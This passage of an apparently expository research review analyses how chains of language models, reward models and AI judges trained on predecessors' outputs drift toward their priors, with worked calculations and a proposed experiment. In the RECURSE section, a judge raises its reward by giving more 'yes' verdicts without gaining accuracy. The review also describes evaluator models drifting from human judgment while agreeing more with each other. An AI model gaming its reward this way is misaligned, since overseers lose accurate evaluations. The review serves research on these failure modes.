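These are the results for LLaMA-2-7B. Ordinary human text scored 0.43. Without a filter, accuracy on a separate test of interpreting new combinations of familiar parts followed the same pattern, rising from 0.34 to 0.39 and then falling to 0.21.

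Guo and colleagues explain the rise and fall with an idea from experiments on human language. Learners favour patterns that are easy to learn, which at first makes a language more systematic. If nobody needs to be understood, the language keeps getting simpler until it no longer distinguishes between meanings. This does not happen in chains of people who also have to communicate.

The quality filter represented the need to communicate. A larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, scored each passage on whether a reader could recover its information, whether it was consistent and whether a summary could preserve its meaning. Only the top 70% passed to the next generation. Chains that instead kept a random 70% ended at 0.33, statistically indistinguishable from chains with no filter. Selecting for quality, rather than reducing the amount of data, therefore kept the language compositional. Chains filtered by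 a judge from a different model family ended at 0.47, almost the same as those filtered by LLaMA-2-13B.

This fits the view that a chain's end point depends on more than the prior, because the filter brings in judgments from outside the chain. But those judgments came from another model, so the filter may have partly replaced the learner's preferences with that model's.

To check whether the early rise only reflected the removal of inconsistencies from the natural seed text, Guo and colleagues ran further chains from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. The score began at 0.52, reached 0.54 in the third generation and fell to 0.33 by the tenth. They conclude that removing inconsistencies cannot explain the early rise. But the rise in these chains was only 0.02, while the final scores of the five unfiltered runs from natural text spanned 0.04, so it could be due to chance.

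A rise followed by a fall in compositionality is also less distinctive than the team suggests. A chain can change in several ways at once as it converges to the learners' prior. If it loses irregular exceptions quickly and useful distinctions slowly, compositionality will rise and then fall, even if communication plays no special role.

The two seeds led to 0.31 and 0.33, which is the best evidence that these chains were approaching a common end point. They had probably not reached it, since the unfiltered score was still dropping by about 0.02 per generation between the seventh and tenth. Guo and colleagues estimate in one place that 95% of the change would be complete by generation 17, and in another that convergence would take 25 to 30 generations.

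It is also unclear how the seed entered the chain. In the published algorithm, the unmodified base model writes the first batch of text, so the seed could have influenced the chain only through the prompts. If the team followed the algorithm exactly, the score of 0.43 in generation 1 is the base model's own level, and the later fall to 0.31 is a move away from the prior. If they instead trained the first model on the seed text, the published algorithm omits that step.

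Each condition had five independent runs. The team notes that with so few runs, a nominal 95% confidence interval contains the true value only about 81% to 83% of the time. The team repeated the work with Mistral-7B and obtained a peak score of 0.48 and a final score of 0.34. This is useful evidence that the pattern is not specific to one model, but both models went through the same procedure, so only an independent replication could address doubts about the procedure.

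### Model collapse and convergence to a prior

Guo and colleagues present their results as an account of model collapse, the loss of rare cases and variety. Kenny Smith, Simon Kirby, Shangmin Guo and Thomas Griffiths had already connected iterated learning to model collapse in a one-page letter to *Nature*, *Cultural evolution can help to interpret AI model collapse* (2024). Princeton University lists the letter under another title, *AI model collapse might be prevented by studying human language transmission*. Guo and colleagues credit it to the team behind an earlier *Nature* paper on model collapse, apparently by mistake.

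The two processes overlap, but collapse can happen even to learners with no preferences, because each generation sees a finite sample. Suppose 10 of 1,000 passages contain a rare phrase, and each model learns the phrase's rate exactly from the previous batch, then writes another 1,000 passages. By chance, the next batch might contain the phrase seven times or thirteen. If a batch contains none, later models never use it. By a standard approximation, the chance that the phrase has disappeared is about 18% after ten generations and 40% after twenty, and it eventually approaches 100%.

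A learner can bring the phrase back only if its prior gives the phrase some probability. Suppose the learner's prior for the phrase's frequency averages 1% and carries the weight of ten observations. After a batch of 1,000 passages without the phrase, a sampling learner still has about a 7% chance of using it somewhere in the next 1,000. In the long run, the phrase is absent from about 63% of batches, as the prior predicts. The chain keeps losing and recovering the phrase, so variety settles at the prior's level.

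In *Position*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) describe the same need in practical terms. They note that chains of people and of artificial learners can lose the ability to express distinctions, and argue that avoiding this requires some way of reintroducing forgotten words and information. They also warn that researchers use "model collapse" to mean several things, including a growing mismatch with the original data, the loss of rare cases, and a declining benefit from additional training data. The comparison with a prior mainly concerns the loss of rare cases.

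Guo and colleagues' chains show clear signs of this loss. With no filter, the number of different words in use fell from 28,412 to 14,209. The rarest quarter of grammatical constructions kept 32% of their original variety, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. The share of verbs that the models treated as regular rose from 62% to 87% in English, and also rose in German and Turkish.

Exaggeration of a mild preference for regular verbs, or an accumulation of errors, explains the last result better than a prior for regularity does. By generation 10 the models were writing forms such as "goed" and "beed", which an ordinary pretrained English model would almost never produce. If the chain had returned to what the base model writes, those forms should have been just as rare.

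The sampling settings probably contributed. The default temperature was 0.8, and the models chose only from the most probable words that together made up 95% of the probability, so each generation cut off some of the rarest options. By generation 10, the share of regular verbs reached 92% at a temperature of 0.5 and 81% at a temperature of 1. Guo and colleagues treat a lower temperature as a tighter bottleneck, but it also changes how likely the model is to produce each output, so it can change where the chain ends up as well as how quickly it gets there.

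A chain that starts with less variety than its learners' prior would help to distinguish the two processes, because finite sampling can only remove variety, whereas convergence to the prior should add some. The chains that began from perfectly regular text could have provided this test. Their seed contained no irregular verbs, so a model returning to its prior should have started writing "went" again. Guo and colleagues report compositionality for those chains, but not verb forms.

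## What follows for AI models that label training data for their successors

Few experiments have tested chains of models that pass on only judgments, such as "harmful" or "6 out of 10", so predictions about labelers depend heavily on which of the theorem's assumptions hold for them.

### Whether successive labelers share a prior

The theorem requires every learner to have the same prior. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found lasting differences between labelers from different companies, even though developers pretrain their models on overlapping text from the web. The labelers in the study were reward models, which score answers so that another model can learn to write high-scoring ones. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model.

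In earlier work, the same group had used ten reward models to score every word in the models' vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love". A model that the same developer built on Meta's Llama with the same preference data gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom". For the 2026 paper, the group tested the same ten models with 54 prompts instead of three. Llama-based models ranked words about achievement higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the pretrained models, before any instruction training.

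AI models that label training data have a pretraining prior that researchers can measure, but it varies between model families. A chain could meet the assumption that all learners share the same prior if it stays with one base model, but not if its developer switches from one family to another.

### How fast a labeler would drift

Suppose a labeler has to estimate what share of a certain kind of borderline request is harmful. Its prior is a Beta distribution with a mean of 0.3 and the weight of ten observations, and the seed labels put the share at 0.7. Each labeler samples a share from its posterior, labels N new requests "harmful" with that probability, and passes those labels on. If x of the N labels say "harmful", the next labeler's average estimate is

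(x + 3) / (N + 10)

On average, each generation keeps N/(N + 10) of the gap between the labels and the prior mean of 0.3.

| Labels passed on (N) | Share of the gap kept | Generations needed to halve the gap | Average estimate after five generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 1 | 0.31 |
| 90 | 90% | about 7 | 0.54 |
| 990 | 99% | about 69 | 0.68 |
| 100,000 | 99.99% | about 6,900 | 0.70 |

If a developer trained two labelers a year, the gap would take more than three years to halve with 90 labels, and about 35 years with 990. These figures are averages over many chains. The estimates in a single chain fluctuate, and in the long run they spread around 0.3 with a standard deviation of about 0.14.

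A change of model can easily outweigh such slow drift. With 990 labels, the average estimate moves by only 0.004 in the first generation. When Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, replaced one Gemini model with another as the judge in an evaluation system, the gap between the judge's scores and a fixed set of human labels shifted by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Although these figures measure different things, the comparison suggests that one change of model could shift judgments more than ten generations of drift would.

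Switching also changes where the chain settles. Suppose half the labelers have the prior above, and the other half have a prior centred on 0.7 with the weight of 90 observations. If the two kinds come in random order and each labeler passes on 90 labels, the average settles at 0.63. This is higher than 0.5, the average of the two prior means, because labelers with the stronger prior are influenced less by the labels they receive.

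### What hard labels do

The labelers in this example choose each label at random, in proportion to their estimate. In practice, developers often record only the label that the model rates most probable, called a hard label. Hard labeling differs from the behavior of the maximising learner discussed earlier, who picks the most probable rule but still makes occasional errors when applying it.

If a labeler can't tell the borderline requests apart, hard labeling gives them all the same label. If each labeler in the chain with 90 labels uses its average estimate, the first labeler's estimate is 0.66, so it marks all 90 new requests "harmful". This raises the second labeler's estimate to 0.93, and it and every later labeler also mark every request "harmful". The chain has exaggerated its seed, and the prior no longer affects the labels. With fewer than ten seed labels, 70% of them "harmful",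 the first estimate would fall below 0.5 and the chain would settle permanently on "harmless". The number of labels therefore determines whether hard labeling exaggerates the seed or the prior.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022) described the same mechanism in *Data Feedback Loops* for a model that tags photographs. If the model can't distinguish doctors from nurses in pictures, and two thirds of its training labels are "nurse", it will tag every new picture "nurse". They tested this by retraining image models from scratch on a dataset that grew each round with a mixture of human labels and the latest model's labels.

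In one experiment, about 70% of the human labels for certain activities were "female". The first model predicted "female" for those activities 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% when it supplied half. For activities where most labels were "male", the predictions shifted further toward "male". A general bias toward one gender could not produce both changes, so the models were probably exaggerating the majority in their training labels rather than a prior of their own.

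Hard labels do not always have this effect. In another experiment, half the images showed dogs, and the share of dog predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds, even though the model supplied 80% of the new labels. Taori and Hashimoto explain this with a conjecture called distributional generalization, which holds that a classifier that fits its training labels perfectly, including the inconsistent ones, tends to reproduce their proportions on new examples, even though it always gives its top choice. Language models often do not fit their training data that closely, so developers can't count on the same stability from them. In Taori and Hashimoto's GPT-2 experiments, repetitive punctuation more than doubled over 13 rounds when the model searched for the most probable text, but rose only slightly when it sampled.

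### Human labels and filters

The theorem also assumes that each learner sees only its predecessor's data. Most developers would add some new human labels, and Taori and Hashimoto proved a limit on how far a model can then drift. Let m be the number of human labels and k the number of model labels added in each round. If training never shifts a model's bias from that of its training data by more than δ, the total shift stays within

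δ × (m + k) / m

The limit is 2δ when half the new labels come from people and 5δ when a fifth do, and there is no limit when none do.

The Beta example gives a more exact answer for sampled labels. Suppose nine of the 90 labels in each generation are new human labels, and that on average 70% of human labels are "harmful". The average estimate settles at 0.49, the same as a single labeler would reach from nine human labels alone. In the long run, the other 81 labels contribute no information. If 99 of 990 labels come from people, the average settles at 0.66, although the proportion of human labels is the same. The average here depends on the number of human labels rather than their proportion, because a larger batch also makes δ smaller.

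Developers also filter labels before training on them. Checking labels against human answers adds outside information, which can keep a chain from drifting toward the prior. If developers instead keep only the labels a model is confident about, they add no outside information. This filter would also remove more labels from borderline categories than from clear ones, which would speed up drift in the categories where the prior already has the most influence.

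### Which categories would drift first

N in these calculations is the number of labels that bear on one judgment, so it can be small even in a large dataset. If only 90 of 10,000 labels concern a rare kind of request, judgments about that kind will drift as quickly as in the second row of the table, while judgments about common kinds will hardly change.

Ambiguity has a similar effect because it makes each label less informative. In the two-rule example, if teachers err four times in ten instead of one in ten, it takes more than five labels to provide as much evidence as one did before.

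Research on self-distillation, in which a model learns from the predictions of an identical predecessor, supports the same conclusion without assuming Bayesian learners. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) analyses a regression method that fits a function to labels while penalising complicated functions. *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance* (Borup and Andersen, 2021) studies a version in which one can break the labels down into separate patterns, and each round keeps a fraction d/(d + λ) of a pattern, where d measures how strongly the data support it and λ is the size of the penalty. This fraction has the same form as N/(N + 10).

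With λ = 10, a pattern with d = 90 keeps 59% of its strength after five rounds, and a pattern with d = 10 keeps 3%. Every pattern shrinks toward zero, which corresponds to the prior. Mobahi and colleagues showed that the process eventually removes every pattern, but that the first few rounds can improve accuracy by removing noise. Removing noise is a risk for labelers, since a real but rare distinction can look just like noise. Borup and Andersen showed that mixing in the original labels keeps patterns from disappearing completely. If those labels have a weight of 10% in each round, the stronger pattern settles at 47% of its original strength and the weaker one at 9%.

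### How many labels a network has really seen

The weakest point in all these estimates is N, the number of independent observations, because training a neural network involves no such count. A developer can raise the learning rate or train on the same labels several times, and the network will fit them more closely although they contain no new information. Many labels may repeat one error, and labels about one category may affect judgments in another.

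*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained judges on about 164,000 examples labeled by another judge, which gives an idea of how much data one generation might pass to the next. If all of these examples bore on one judgment and the learner's prior had the weight of ten observations, the gap between the transmitted judgment and the prior would take about 11,400 generations to halve. If only one example in 10,000 bore on it, the gap would halve in about one and a half generations.

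Christian and colleagues provide some evidence on how durable a pretraining prior is. They trained their own Llama- and Gemma-based reward models with identical settings on between 13,000 and 106,000 preference pairs. The difference between the two shrank with more data, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs. Models based on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000. A pair of reward models from another team, trained with a method that preserves more of the original language model, still differed strikingly from each other after more than 630,000.

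Most of the pairs probably had little to do with love or freedom, so the number of relevant labels may have been small, and these figures do not mean that a prior is worth 100,000 labels. A small number of relevant labels would also reconcile the result with the survey experiments by Liu, Xu and colleagues, in which post-training could move a model's political answers almost anywhere when the training answers covered the same questions. A developer who labels a topic thoroughly can probably override the prior there, but the prior can persist for a long time on topics that the labels touch only indirectly.

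### AI reviewers trained on AI reviews

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closer than most to running a chain of labelers in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on official reviews from 2018 to 2023 for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and then used it to review papers from 2024. They trained four successors on different mixtures of these synthetic reviews and official 2024 reviews, with synthetic shares of 0%, 33%, 66% and 100%. All four successors then reviewed the same 2,000 held-out papers.

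Synthetic reviews made the ratings more uniform. With no synthetic reviews, the successor gave 33.4% of papers a 6 and 20.1% a 3. With only synthetic reviews, it gave 40.0% a 6 and 11.2% a 3. The change was largest when 33% of the reviews were synthetic, where 43.3% of papers received a 6 and 8.9% a 3. Weak papers benefited most. Among papers that an official reviewer had rated 3, the share that received a 5 or 6 rose from 54.7% with no synthetic reviews to 68.5% with only synthetic ones.

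The text of the reviews also became more uniform. Ho and colleagues turned each review into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how far apart the reviews were. Three reviews of the same paper became steadily more alike as the synthetic share rose. Reviews of different papers did too, mostly as the share rose from 0% to 33%.

Ho and colleagues also scored the original Llama model before any training on reviews, so we can check whether the successors were returning to its judgments. The last column shows how far the 100% successor was along the way from the 0% successor to the original model, as a share of the total distance.

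| Measure | 0% synthetic | 100% synthetic | Original Llama model | Share of distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of ratings (entropy, in bits) | 2.31 | 2.18 | 1.53 | 16% |
| Difference between reviews of the same paper | 0.159 | 0.142 | 0.075 | 20% |
| Spread of reviews across papers | 0.610 | 0.579 | 0.572 | 81% |
| Ratings that match an official reviewer's | 74.6% | 72.5% | 33.9% | 5% |
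| Average distance from the official rating | 1.146 | 1.152 | 2.679 | 0.4% |

The successors moved toward the original model on every measure, but the last row suggests that their ratings mostly just narrowed. The original model's ratings differed from the official ones by 2.7 points on average, which would hardly be possible if it had given most papers a 5 or 6. If the 100% successor had moved a sixth of the way toward those ratings, its average distance from the official ratings should have risen by about 0.25. It rose by 0.006, which is within the noise. Either a return to the original model or simple narrowing could explain the loss of variety in the text, because the original model wrote the least varied reviews of the three.

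The theory gives little reason to expect a return to the original model here, because this was a continued chain and each successor's prior was closer to the trained reviewer than to the original Llama. The narrowing may also come partly from the sampling settings. Ho and colleagues generated reviews at a temperature of 0.6 and cut off the least probable words, which favours common ratings and phrases regardless of the prior. The 0% successor also learned from a further year of official reviews, so part of the difference could be variety it gained rather than variety the others lost.

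An additional step compared two lines of reviewers. The second reviewer in one line had trained only on official reviews, while the second reviewer in the other had trained on a mix that was one-third synthetic. When the third reviewer in each line trained only on official reviews, the two lines wrote about equally varied reviews of the same paper. When it trained on 33%, 66% or 100% synthetic reviews, the line with earlier synthetic training wrote reviews of the same paper that were 3.0%, 5.1% and 7.9% more alike than the other line's. The effect accumulated over two steps of training on synthetic reviews, and one round of official reviews largely removed it. Two steps are too few to tell where the chain would have ended.

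### A judge trained on its own evaluations

Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *RECURSE*, trained a judge model on its own assessments instead of training a successor. The judge reads an answer and a list of rules, explains its reasoning, and decides whether the answer meets each rule. A copy of the judge then scores that reasoning from 0 to 4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring evaluations more likely, and the copy receives the judge's new weights after every step. The reward uses no human labels, but the team used 100 prompts with human-checked answers to decide when to stop training.

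The results for Qwen3.5-9B, the smaller of two Qwen models, were as follows. All figures are percentages except the one for the summaries, which is a correlation with human ratings.

| Test | Before training | Chosen stopping point, near step 130 | End of training, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult rules, human-checked | 60.8 | 73.7 | 75.9 |
| Full sets of rules in the same style | 92.1 | 95.3 | 89.7 |
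| Medical answers | 82.5 | 85.9 | 82.9 |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 76.0 | 79.1 | 77.8 |
| Summaries | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |
| Professional tasks | 73.1 | 74.7 | 71.5 |

The judge improved on every test at first. After about step 130, it kept improving on the difficult rules but got worse on the other tests, and its scores for its own reasoning became less accurate. The larger Qwen model and a Gemma model also stopped improving on most tests, but their declines were small.

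The early gains may be consistent with the theory, even though the loop received no new information about which evaluations were right. A model can be better at spotting bad reasoning than at avoiding it, in which case the training would draw out an ability it already had. Such gains should stop once the model's judgments are as good as its ability to check them, which fits the plateau. The rules and the answers also came from outside the loop.

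An earlier version of the procedure shows how a tendency can grow in such a loop. In that version, the copy also answered yes or no, and the reward was the share of yes answers. Over 90 steps, the judge's rate of yes verdicts rose from 73% to 79% and the reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70, but accuracy stayed at 73%. This resembles the exaggeration of a prior, because the model already tended to answer yes. However, yes answers directly increased the reward, so the rate might have risen whatever the model's initial tendency. Switching to a score from 0 to 4 stopped the increase.

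Liu, Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the copy has to change along with the judge. When they froze the copy at its original weights, accuracy on the difficult rules reached only 62.7%. But a separate, larger model did almost as well as the changing copy on that test, and better on summaries and paired answers. Their evidence shows more clearly that the checker must be capable than that it must change with the judge.

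They also extended the chain by using the judge's preferences to train another model. A model trained on the improved judge's labels scored 81.5% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 79.0% for one trained on the original judge's labels and 80.9% with no such training. So a judge's quality can affect whether the model that learns from it gets better or worse.

Agreement between a judge and its copy would not have revealed the decline after step 130. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, calls this kind of problem meta-evaluation drift, in which models that evaluate one another become more consistent while moving away from human judgment. Developers need some fixed human labels to detect it.

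### A decisive test

An experiment could separate the three views about where a chain of labelers ends if it measured the prior first and then ran reset chains from opposite seeds. One design would be:

1. Choose one base model and several categories of borderline requests. Ask the model to label requests from each category without any examples, in the format that the chain will use. Repeat this with several wordings, because the prompt is part of what makes up a model's prior.
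2. Train separate copies of the model on different numbers of labels, with known shares of "harmful", and record how far each copy's judgments move. This replaces the fraction N/(N + 10) with a measured value for each category.
3. Start chains from seed labels on both sides of the model's own judgment. For a category that the model labels "harmful" 30% of the time, the seeds might say 10% and 70%, with a third set at 30%.
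4. Run every chain with several label counts. In half the chains, sample each label from the model's probabilities, and in the other half record the most probable label.
5. Use new requests in every generation, apply no filter, and have each generation also label one fixed set of requests that people have labeled.

The fixed set comes from Li, who used it to tell whether a score fell because the product got worse or because the judge changed. Since the requests and human labels stay the same, only a change in the judge can alter the gap between its judgments and those labels. Li also found that a common statistical check, repeated after every new observation, gave false alarms in 75% of simulations where nothing had changed. The experimenters should therefore decide in advance which generations to compare, or use a test designed for continuous monitoring.

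The test needs dozens of chains in each condition because, with 90 labels, the average estimate moves by 0.04 in the first generation, while individual sampling learners vary by about 0.05 around that average.

It also needs categories on which the model's prior is weak. When learners estimate a share, those who maximise choose the peak of the posterior, and a chain of them ends on average at the peak of the prior. For a Beta prior with a mean of 0.3 and the weight of ten observations, the peak is at 0.25, which would be hard to distinguish from 0.3. With the weight of only four observations, the peak is at 0.10.

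With a prior this weak and ten effective labels per generation, the three views predict roughly these shares of "harmful" labels after 20 generations.

| View | Sampled labels | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| The chain ends at the prior | 30% from every seed | 30% from every seed, if the view extends to hard labels, which the proof does not cover |
| The chain exaggerates the prior | Close to 10% from every seed, including the one at 30% | Close to 0% from every seed |
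| The end point depends on more than the prior | 30% from every seed, but 38% if one label in ten comes from people who call 70% of requests harmful | Close to 100% from the seed at 70%, and close to 0% from the other two |

The third view is compatible with almost any result unless its supporters name the additional influence and calculate its effect beforehand, as in the example with human labels. If the chains failed to meet, that alone would also be ambiguous, because slow convergence and permanent dependence on the seed look the same in a short experiment. The measurements in the second step give an estimate of how many generations the chains should need to meet. If chains with sampled labels are still far apart well after that many generations, slow convergence is no longer a good explanation.
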